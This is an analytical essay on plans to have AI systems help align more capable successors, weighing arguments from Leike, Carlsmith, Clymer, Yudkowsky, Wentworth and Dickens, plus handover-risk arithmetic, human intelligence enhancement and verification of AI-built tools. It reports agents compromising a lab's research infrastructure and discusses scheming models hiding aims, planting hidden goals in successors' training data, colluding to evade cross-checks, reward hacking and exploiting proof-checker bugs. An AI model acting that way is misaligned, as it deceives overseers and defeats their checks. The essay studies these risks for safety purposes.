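Jan Leike proposed the modern version of the plan in 2022, while at OpenAI. A complete solution to alignment might be too hard for people to find unaided, so Leike suggested aiming for a "minimal viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. For alignment, this would be an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It wouldn't have to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. Leike also thought it could be useful without being fully aligned, because it wouldn't need to act in the outside world.

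The plan relies on people recognising good research when AI produces it. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. He had also argued that people who couldn't judge an AI's proposal, even with other AI helping them, would have the same trouble with a proposal from a person. Carlsmith points out that the two cases differ because people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but may have no such evidence about an AI.

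OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a project based on this idea. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, would lead a team with four years to solve the core technical problems and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The team had to align the first human-level automated researcher before running such researchers on a large scale. It planned to use AI to help judge work that people find hard to judge, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its tests caught them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

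The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people the same month. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received the promised computing power. The episode is better evidence about how easily a company's priorities can change than about whether bootstrapping can work, because nobody had yet built an AI capable of doing the research.

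OpenAI kept the plan after losing the team. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki write that "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, explains why in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. He adds that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

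Anthropic, which Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, has similar plans. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help align themselves. By August, Anthropic wrote that once Claude surpasses the best human alignment researchers, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors", and it had already tried using a weaker Claude model to train a stronger one. Its report on those experiments cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement.

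That stage may be close. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In the same update, the company retired its alignment goal, which concerned how well Claude follows its published constitution. It is considering which goals would be most effective, and it still plans to keep the constitution public and up to date.

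Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, also expects much to depend on AI's help. Patel (2026) summarises his view in *Paul Christiano*, a November interview. Better grading and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task, should help for the next few generations. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution as they rapidly improve. He isn't comfortable with this. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at around 10%.

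Several approaches could together have a good chance of success even if each one will probably fail. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. Current approaches probably aren't independent, though, since a model that can hide its aims from one of them may be able to hide them from the others. People would also need to know which one had worked.

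### Carlsmith's argument for the indirect route

Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for people to align superintelligence by themselves. He now thinks that was the wrong question. He compares that direct route with one that goes through an "alignment MVP", short for Leike's minimal viable product. By this he means AI that can safely do every kind of thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. His argument has four steps:

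1. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, and weaker AI could be one too. Building an alignment MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
2. If people could build an aligned superintelligence without AI's help, they could also build an alignment MVP.
3. With an alignment MVP, they could still do whatever they could have done without it, and do it faster. So whenever the direct route works, the indirect one works too.
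4. The reverse may be false. People might be able to build an alignment MVP but not an aligned superintelligence, and then only the indirect route would work.

An alignment MVP that matched the best human researchers would mainly save time. To solve a problem that people could never solve, it would have to be somewhat better than those researchers or help build AI that is.

Building a helper first makes sense when the job is hard to do alone, the help would make a big difference, and the helper is much easier to build than the job is to do. Carlsmith gives folding laundry as a job where it doesn't make sense, but he thinks alignment plausibly meets all three conditions. One could dispute the third by arguing that an expert-level AI alignment researcher already presents nearly all the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to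 bring additional problems.

Some critics deride the plan as getting AI to do our "alignment homework". Carlsmith questions whether anyone assigned this work to humans in the first place. People accept that AI will take over coding and cancer research, and few expect human programmers to build a superintelligence without AI's help.

The argument compares two routes, so it can be sound even if neither would work. It also concerns only what people can build, but a developer would need to know that a particular model was an alignment MVP and not a schemer imitating one. If neither route works, the remaining options are to do without superintelligence or to enhance human researchers, for instance through emulation. Carlsmith thinks AI research could help even then by producing evidence of the danger, which might persuade people to stop.

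### Testable research first

Carlsmith would start by automating the research that people are best at judging, then use it to help them judge the rest. The easiest results to judge are improvements in a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how rarely it flatters its users. Ordinary science takes more interpretation, but experiments and mathematics settle many disagreements. In what he calls conceptual research, people have neither and can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy, and they often go on disagreeing.

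Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people have to check it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Researchers have trained a model on insecure code, for example, and found that it became notably misaligned. They can repeat such experiments quickly on computers and change a model's internals directly, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Work on overall strategy, or on dangers that nobody can yet test for, is more conceptual.

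Once AI can do the testable work, researchers could use it to find out which methods help people judge research they don't understand. To test whether a debate between two AIs helps, they could choose a question whose answer they know, have one AI argue for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and see which persuades a judge who doesn't know the answer. In a harder test, they would train a model without recent results in string theory, then have physicists who know little string theory try to reproduce those results with the model's help.

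Conceptual questions are harder to use in such tests because fewer of them have agreed answers. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI can help readers find the ones they missed. Researchers could also test forecasting methods on events after a model's training data ends, or in a simulated society that they can run forward to check the forecasts.

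Researchers can also study how a model's behaviour carries over from one task to another. If they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results on level 2 would be some evidence that the model will also behave well on level 3. This test doesn't work on a scheming model, which might do well on level 2 so that people will trust it with level 3.

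The plan might also avoid being circular by starting with testable research. People can build an AI that does physics without first making many discoveries in physics, and Carlsmith thinks something similar may be true of alignment. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If they needed a lot of AI help with such advances, it would have to come from something other than an alignment MVP. Some conceptual work must still come first, because someone has to combine the experimental results into an argument that the first alignment MVP is safe.

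### When people can defer to AI

Bootstrapping doesn't require people to hand everything over once AI reaches expert level. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research safe or good. Before then, AI could work continuously while people reviewed the results and stepped in only when they found a problem. Review wouldn't delay every experiment, but people would have to find each problem while it could still be fixed. In principle, this could continue even after AI became much better than people at alignment research. Pachocki also wants people to stay involved, and considers this a harder problem than automating the research.

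The safety researcher Joshua Clymer focuses on a further milestone, AI that people trust enough to replace human researchers. His *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a demanding version of the plan and an easier one. In the demanding version, developers first build AI they could trust with unlimited power. To pass what Clymer calls the "god emperor test", the AI would have to keep democratic institutions in charge even if it could do whatever it liked. Clymer thinks today's training methods might produce such an AI but admits that most people would fail the test. A college friend who seemed kind and ethical once told Clymer that, given the chance, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

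In the easier version, the AI only has to follow instructions reliably on hard research tasks. Suppose developers can check that it does so on machine learning projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They could then ask it to build a successor they can trust with 24-month projects. The successor would build a model for still longer projects, or for work in other fields, and so on. If project length doubled each time, ten handovers would take developers from one-year projects to projects of about a thousand years.

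Clymer suggests that an AI limited to 12-month projects could supervise one that does 24-month projects by having many copies of the weaker model work together to grade one copy of the stronger model. The weaker model could also write forecasting questions about past events, look up what happened, and keep the answers from its successor. It could then grade forecasts that it couldn't have made itself. These methods have limits, because people can't always divide a long project into shorter ones, and no historical record contains the right way to align a future model.

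Clymer's account implies that people can defer to AI when the new work closely resembles work on which they have already checked it. Nobody has to trust a model in a situation wildly different from its training, and no model has to align one vastly smarter than itself. People still have to align the first model in the series. Clymer thinks this is notably easier than building AI that would pass the god emperor test, but accepts that models capable of hard research might scheme by default. Projects that look alike to people may also look very different to a schemer. For example, it might complete 12-month projects honestly until it was given one to build its successor.

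### The odds over ten handovers

Small risks add up over a series of handovers from one AI generation to the next. If each handover has a 95% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, ten handovers all succeed about 60% of the time, and twenty only about 36%. For a 90% chance that all ten succeed, each would need to be about 99% reliable. Nobody has measured how reliable a handover is, so these figures only illustrate how demanding a long series would be.

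Some handovers will probably be riskier than others. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' plans might work but, according to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. Early successes may therefore be a poor guide to the handovers that matter most. If nine handovers each have a 99% chance of success and one has a 60% chance, the whole series has about a 55% chance, but a developer who had seen only the nine would expect a much higher one.

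Supporters can reply that this calculation treats every fault as permanent, when later generations may repair them. Clymer describes a "basin of instruction following", in which partly aligned AI builds better-aligned AI, much as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom. People can make repairs too. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early AGI make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that would let them change course if a model turned out to be misaligned.

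Suppose a sound generation still has a 5% chance of producing a faulty successor, but a faulty generation has some chance of producing a sound one. The chance that the latest generation is sound then depends heavily on this repair rate:

| Repair rate | Sound after 10 handovers | Sound after 50 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

For any repair rate *r* above zero, the chance eventually settles at *r*/(*r* + 0.05). With no repair, it keeps falling towards zero.

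A faulty generation can be repaired only if its faults can be discovered and it does no irreversible harm first. An AI that makes honest mistakes may meet this condition, since it has no reason to stop people or its successors from correcting them. A schemer would try to hide its aims and pass them on, so the chance of repair could be close to zero. Suppose that 4% of handovers from a sound generation introduce honest faults, which the next generation repairs half the time, and that every generation also has a 1% chance of producing a schemer, which nobody ever repairs. The chance that the latest generation is sound would then be 84% after ten handovers and 56% after fifty.

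Developers have already had to deal with some serious faults. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra, released after the incident, significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits advances the company had long been working on. But the agents in the July incident left evidence that people could find. A model that concealed its aims might leave much less, especially as models' written reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

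## The case that these plans assume what they are meant to provide

People who call these plans circular may mean that any AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use without a solution. Critics often add three other objections: that people couldn't recognise a correct solution if an AI gave them one, that nobody should risk so much on an untried method, and that the promise of AI's help later gives companies an excuse to build dangerous AI now. Only the first objection is strictly about circularity, so a supporter who shows that a plan isn't circular still has to answer the other three.

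### A helper strong enough to be a threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the strict version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Nor does he ask for perfection. He would accept a powerful AGI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument has four main premises:

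1. People have to get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it.
2. Within about two years of the first developer being able to build such an AI, several others will be able to as well. A safe but weak AI does nothing to stop them.
3. The first developer therefore needs an AI that can do something drastic enough to prevent the others from building an unaligned one. Yudkowsky's example is destroying every GPU in the world, which he doesn't advocate and considers a mild overestimate of the power required.
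4. No AI that powerful is safe just because of its limits, and people couldn't check its plan beforehand. If they could foresee everything the plan would do, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field.

If all four are true, people have to align the AI before using it for the task that was supposed to protect them from unaligned AI. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, apply similar reasoning to alignment research in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, an AI able to discover the right techniques by itself "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Leahy and colleagues, quoted in Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, complain that in step-by-step plans "alignment gets implicitly solved" along the way, without anyone explaining how.

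The third premise is probably the easiest to dispute. Carlsmith, following Paul Christiano, replies that no single act has to save the world. AI could help improve computer security, monitor chips and detect rogue AI, and many such improvements together might reduce the danger as much as one drastic act. None of them obviously requires an AI that could overpower everyone.

Carlsmith also thinks the first premise proves less than it seems to. Nobody can safely test whether an AI would take over the world if it had the chance, but people often predict behaviour in situations they haven't tested. Someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a butcher's knife, that he won't stab them with it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a comparison with space travel, where engineers expect a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth.

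Kraus objects that the book never explains why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to take over. If abilities grow gradually, methods that worked on one model may keep working on the next. Some model would still be the first that could take over, and its developers might not recognise it, but they would already have tested one nearly as capable.

The book's story offers a rough check on this. In it, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training and later takes over the world. In November 2026, as Tao and Aaronson reported, Levent Alpöge used an internal Anthropic model to prove a more general version of that hypothesis, and no takeover has followed. This is some evidence that AI can do research at the highest level before it can overpower everyone, at least where a computer can check the results. The evidence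 is limited because alignment may require abilities that mathematics doesn't, and because an AI waiting for a better opportunity would look just as harmless.

### A client who can't judge the work

Even a harmless AI that wanted to help might not give people what they need. John Wentworth makes this argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), which begins with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, but the client doesn't know enough to understand, so a less honest expert could have drawn something that looked right to the client.

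Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. They wouldn't know what to ask for, and for the same reason they couldn't tell a good adviser from a confident bad one. In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, and the model predicts what text would usually follow that question. Interpretability researchers correctly report that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer had nothing to do with whether the plan would work, and trial and error can't fix a mistake that people don't know they have made.

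Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about human researchers in *AGI Ruin*, which describes alignment as a field without a "recognition function to distinguish real progress". In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky points out that effective altruists spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, and couldn't work out who was right even though both men were honest. He expects them to do worse with an alien mind that may be lying.

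A reviewer replies below Wentworth's essay that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, even a person who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. Developers could also train an AI to explain its answers as clearly as possible. The reviewer accepts that an AI trained to explain familiar subjects might not explain alignment well, and that a reckless company might get reckless advice from its AI and follow it.

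Even if judging proposals is easier than inventing them, it may not be reliable enough. Suppose 5 of an AI's 100 proposals would work, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. On average they would accept 4.5 good proposals and 19 bad ones, so fewer than one in five accepted proposals would work. For 90% of accepted proposals to work, reviewers could accept only about one in 190 of the bad ones. Rejecting many good proposals would be less of a problem, because the AI can produce more.

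Wentworth thinks better interfaces would help a little. He gives the example of an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the flap lever. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. But a designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, so he mainly advises people to learn more about aligning AI much smarter than themselves. Even partial knowledge would make them better clients. His argument supports doing more human research first, and doesn't rule out using AI later. It also suggests that a halt wouldn't be enough by itself, since people who can't recognise a correct solution from an AI may not recognise one from a colleague either.

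### Wooden rockets

Dickens (2025), in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, argues that people can reject the plan without finding a specific flaw in it. He takes the companies' reliance on AI as an admission that they don't expect to solve alignment themselves. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, nobody has ever had slightly superhuman AI do most of the work on anything, and failure could kill everyone. He concludes that people in this position shouldn't go ahead.

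He asks readers to imagine NASA trying to reach the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. NASA builds its rockets from wood, which the fuel would burn up, and has no theory of how to make a better material. It says not to worry, because it used maple in 2020 and has since moved on to oak.

The comparison shows why steady improvement may be poor evidence that a method will eventually succeed. A model that flatters its users less than the previous one may be no closer to being a safe superintelligence. However, everyone knows wood is the wrong material for a rocket, while people disagree about whether today's alignment methods have a comparable limit.

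Dickens's follow-up, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, considers what would happen if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. Earlier steam pumps hadn't needed brakes, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without them and allegedly crashed it into a wall. An AI developer might leave out something equally simple and have no chance to add it later. In what he calls an off-the-cuff estimate, Dickens puts the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10% even if alignment is easy and methods that work on weaker models also work on superintelligence.

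One commenter on the follow-up agrees that the plan's risk is unacceptably high, and says most people working on alignment would agree. But an unacceptable risk may be far below 50%, so their agreement doesn't show that the plan will probably fail. Another commenter asks why new and catastrophic problems should be likely at the next step just because they are possible at every step.

A better reply compares the plan with the alternatives. A 20% chance of catastrophe is indefensible if a halt would reduce it to 5%, but a company might reasonably accept it if the only alternative is a rival's plan with a 40% chance. Dickens considers this the strongest defence of the companies, though he thinks it's wrong. Carlsmith thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up now on using advanced AI for alignment, because a long halt would be so hard to achieve. Much of the disagreement over prudence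 is therefore about whether governments could stop AI development for long enough.

Carlsmith also wants developers to try very hard to automate alignment research before anyone decides that it can't work. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay worries that effort may not be enough. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can usually recover from a failure and try again, but a failure of alignment may be permanent. Capabilities research may be easier to automate than safety research, and the commenter would use law or social pressure to slow capabilities research.

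### When a plan becomes an excuse

A promise that AI will solve alignment later can do harm now if it makes companies or governments more willing to accept dangerous AI. Dickens complains that companies never admit in their published plans that the risk of killing everyone is unacceptably high, or say that they would prefer a coordinated slowdown. The public then takes the danger less seriously, which makes a slowdown harder to agree on. Safety-minded developers then follow a dangerous plan because they see no better option, although their own reassuring plans helped to create that situation.

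This argument assumes that describing the danger more frankly would increase support for restraint, and that companies would then build less dangerous AI or build it later. If both assumptions are true, the promise could do harm even if AI would eventually have provided what was promised.

Carlsmith accepts that people might use the idea as cover for dangerous development, but he argues for judging its soundness separately and looking for other ways to limit the misuse. He also shares the worry about complacency. People still have a great deal of work to do before they can rely on AI, and he wants detailed accounts of how they would hand work over to it responsibly.

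Carlsmith is less convincing on a related worry, that the plan distracts from restraint. He argues that AI-assisted safety work isn't a distraction because it deserves a substantial share of people's effort. That may be right for researchers' time, but it doesn't address the effect on politicians who hear that AI will solve the problem. In *AI for AI safety*, he concedes that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the brink while promising to stop at the last moment. He now works at Anthropic, as he discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he writes only for himself.

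The companies' record doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which fits the critics' account. But OpenAI also paused some of its training in July 2026, and Pachocki's warning about scaling at full speed is closer to the admission Dickens wanted. Nobody knows what the companies would have done if they had never expected AI's help. A plan would be harder to use as an excuse if it stated in advance which results would make the company stop.

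### A long halt and cleverer people

Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. In 2022, *AGI Ruin* warned that an agreement among the leading developers would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely. So critics also need a way to use the time a halt would give them.

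Many of these plans would use the technology to make people smarter. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own blind spots and get alignment right on the first try. It calls people "pre-aligned", since they share basic motives, and other people have some chance of telling which of them are kind. This is also an answer to Wentworth's problem, because someone who can't judge a researcher's work may still have good reasons to trust the researcher. The page adds that success is neither easy nor guaranteed.

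The proposed methods include choosing among embryos, editing genes before birth, editing genes in adult brains, and connecting brains to computers. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* describes a round of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for work on human self-enhancement.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make AGI less likely to kill everyone. Causing a disaster usually takes less understanding than preventing one, so extra intelligence should help the people trying to prevent it more. This matters most for problems that people can't solve by trial and error. Cleverer people might also cure diseases and create wealth, which would weaken one of the main arguments for building AGI.

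One objection is that some of these cleverer people would go to work for AI companies. tsvibt replies that they would understand the danger better, and that it would be harder to keep building AGI if most of the cleverest people said it was lethal. But very clever people already build advanced AI, and tsvibt admits that intelligence doesn't prevent self-deception.

### Decades of waiting

Human enhancement also depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (beren, 2025) lists what it would take to create highly enhanced people in large numbers. Scientists would need to grow eggs and sperm from other cells, which they have done in mice but not in humans. They would need artificial wombs, but no animal embryo has developed from fertilisation to birth in one. They would also need to know which genes to change and how to make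 many changes at once without errors.

beren estimates that this would take 15 to 30 years, and the children would then need at least 20 years to grow up. With time for them to do the research, the total comes to at least 40 to 50 years. Money could increase the numbers but wouldn't make the children grow up faster. At a guess of $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million children, about as many as are born in China.

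A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* makes the same objection about time: if AGI arrives within 15 years, an enhanced child born today won't yet be a researcher. The advocate answers that speeding up the work by 10 years would still reduce the risk if AGI is 40 or 50 years away. That answer is weak in late 2026 unless there is also a halt to AI development. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the methods are speculative.

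Critics have a better answer to the charge that their own plan is circular. The plan requires time and a halt but no aligned AI, because people can develop these methods through ordinary biology without relying on an AI they don't trust. The plan does less well by Dickens's standard, because nobody has ever enforced a worldwide halt on a technology for 50 years or bred people to solve a particular problem.

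The enhanced people might not be trustworthy either. beren argues that people are often selfish, that power corrupts them, and that clever ones can plan a betrayal for years. Developers can copy an AI, restore an earlier version and read some of its thoughts, but they can't do any of this with a person. They would also have to worry about each enhanced person separately, whereas they can copy one well-aligned AI as often as they like. But if that AI has a hidden fault, every copy will have it too. The objection is strongest against people far beyond any human who has lived, and the proposal on Yudkowsky and Soares's website is for people only a step or two beyond Einstein.

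### The help some critics would accept

Some critics accept a role for AI. Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could assist with interpretability research, but warn that people who can find a problem may still be unable to fix it. Wentworth mainly wants people to understand alignment better before they delegate it to AI. Carlsmith distinguishes critics who think ordinary researchers could make the necessary breakthrough from those, like MIRI's leaders, who think people need enhancement first.

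*Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* suggests that AI could help with the enhancement, using systems more capable than GPT-4 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but less capable than AGI. Some people consider this safer than having AI work on alignment, because alignment research requires thinking about human psychology, computer security and how AI systems might outwit people, and studying genes doesn't. Carlsmith agrees that this is an advantage of narrower work, but points out that today's leading models have already learned about all these subjects from the internet, so developers would have to train quite different ones to get the full benefit.

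## Does the helper have to be trusted already?

Even a narrow AI that only edited genes or traced neurons could sabotage the work. Critics who would accept such help must therefore ask, as supporters of the more ambitious plans must, whether people can trust a tool built by an AI they don't trust.

In the circularity test, a plan fails if only the finished tool can supply the safety property that people need before they use the AI. People can sometimes avoid this by inspecting the tool, since a sound tool is safe to use whoever made it. How well inspection works depends on the tool:

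| Tool | What people must check | How cheaply | Who can check it | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written proof | Every step of the proof | Very cheaply, by computer | Anyone with a proof checker | The specification, the checker and the hardware |
| Explanation of a network | Its predictions, and the effects of changing the network | Cheaply per test, but there are millions of features | Developers, with help from other models | Every case nobody tried |
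| Brain emulation | The wiring, the cell models and the copy's behaviour | Very expensively | Neuroscientists, and people who knew the original | That nobody tampered with the copy's values |
| More capable successor model | Its work and its behaviour in tests | At a cost that rises with the length of the tasks | Weaker models, and people supervising them | Its behaviour when it could get away with something |

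Testing an explanation of a network's behaviour on random cases can't rule out rare failures. If the explanation correctly predicts the behaviour in each of a million randomly chosen cases, researchers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three cases per million. A model that answers a billion questions could still depart from the explanation up to about 3,000 times, and a scheming model could choose when to do so.

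Inspecting the finished tool also doesn't stop the AI from misbehaving while building it. An AI could copy itself to another computer while writing a valid proof. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure in July 2026, so the risk is realistic. An AI that can only send proofs to a checker is fairly easy to confine, but one that runs a neuroscience laboratory is much harder to confine because it has to order chemicals and instruct staff.

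### Faults in the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", because a corrupted checker could approve anything. Even checkers written by people have bugs, and AI has become good at finding them. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug in the kernel, Lean's core checker. The bug mattered little because anyone who could exploit it already had easier ways to cheat.

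Six days later, Lean's developers fixed a more serious bug, which Ramana Kumar had found. When the kernel simplified certain nested definitions, it dropped some of their parameters without checking them. A malicious program could use this to make the kernel accept any statement as proven, even a false one. According to the release notes (2026), this worked even with comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

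One defence is to run several checkers written by different people. A website run by Lean (2026) hosts such checkers so that disagreements between them will expose bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a repository with a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed both the kernel and one of these checkers, nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. (The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1.) Two checkers are unlikely to share a bug by accident, but a dishonest prover can look for a different bug in each. The defence still helped, because the cheat needed two bugs. It also relied on a week-old version of nanoda, whose developers had only just fixed the bug.

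Some faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. A fault in a low-level function that cuts text into pieces caused this, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Still, verified software rarely fails because of bugs in the checker. According to Computer Things, a programming newsletter, wrong requirements are a more common cause. Its example is a "provably correct" function called *inc*, short for increment, that subtracts one. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software for drones whose proof assumed that both aircraft were flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude.

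Ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a Claude agent attacked the code with the proofs removed. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program itself, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. It also crashed the part that reads archives, which no proof covered, using a 156-byte file that gave the size of its contents as several exabytes. People could therefore rely on the ten agents' work where the proofs applied, without knowing anything about the agents' motives, but they needed other evidence for the rest.

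### A compiler that reproduces its own flaw

Programmers faced a similar problem long before modern AI. A compiler turns source code into machine code, and many compilers are written in the language they compile, so each version compiles the next. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a flaw could survive this process without appearing in any source code.

Thompson begins with a harmless example. In the C language, "\v" stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. To add this to a compiler, a programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler already translates "\v" to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler builds it into the next one it compiles.

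A malicious programmer can pass on something worse in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the login program of the Unix operating system and gives it a secret extra password.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions when compiling it.
3. Compile this version, install it, and delete both additions from the source.

The source code for both the compiler and the login program is now clean, but anyone who recompiles the compiler gets another corrupted one. Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Similar flaws in a chip's built-in instructions would be even harder to find.

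An AI that helps to train its successor is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose it adds training examples that give the next model a hidden aim, and part of that aim is to do the same to the model after that. The developers could then remove the first AI from the process and read every line of the training program without finding where the aim came from. This is one way a fault could become permanent in a series of handovers.

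### Comparing two compilers

Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a way to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. Suppose a suspect compiler comes as an executable *A* with published source code *s*, and *A* is supposed to be what you get when *A* compiles *s*. The method has three steps:

1. Compile *s* with a different compiler, which produces an executable *B*.
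2. Compile *s* again with *B*, which produces *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

*B* will usually look nothing like *A*, because different compilers produce different machine code. But if *A* has not been tampered with, *A* and *B* are both translations of *s* and should do the same thing. When both compile *s*, their outputs should be identical, so *C* should match *A* exactly. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden code, *C* won't contain it, so the two will differ. The method requires the suspect compiler to be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input.

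Wheeler proved mathematically that this works and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and one he had corrupted on purpose. The second compiler can be slow or lack features, and it can even be malicious, as long as its malicious code doesn't affect this test. Defenders can choose it after the attack or write their own, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler they might pick.

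A match shows only that the source code accurately describes the executable, and someone still has to read the source. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code to programs to report on their use. Wheeler cites this as an example of what the method typically couldn't detect.

In a mailing-list exchange about the dissertation, Evron (2009) argued that the chain of trust could extend far beyond the compiler, until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can include many of the other components in that chain. He accepts that the method is harder to apply to hardware, because there's no cheap way to check that a chip matches its design.

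### Would a second AI be independent?

The obvious way to apply Wheeler's idea to AI is to have another model check the first one's work, but the two may share blind spots or bad aims. This could happen even if they come from different companies, because such models learn from much of the same internet text, and some learn from text that other models wrote.

If two models each miss 10% of hidden faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the second model instead misses 60% of the faults that get past the first, both will miss 6%, and the second check helps much less than it seems to. Developers can estimate how much the models' mistakes overlap by planting faults and counting how many get past both. But this test wouldn't show whether two scheming models would cooperate to hide a fault that mattered to them.

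Copies of one model provide very little independence, even if developers give them different instructions. Independent models would need different developers, substantially different training data, and no way to pass messages to each other. An older model, or a narrow one that knows only about proofs or microscope images, may be a better check than a rival company's newest model.

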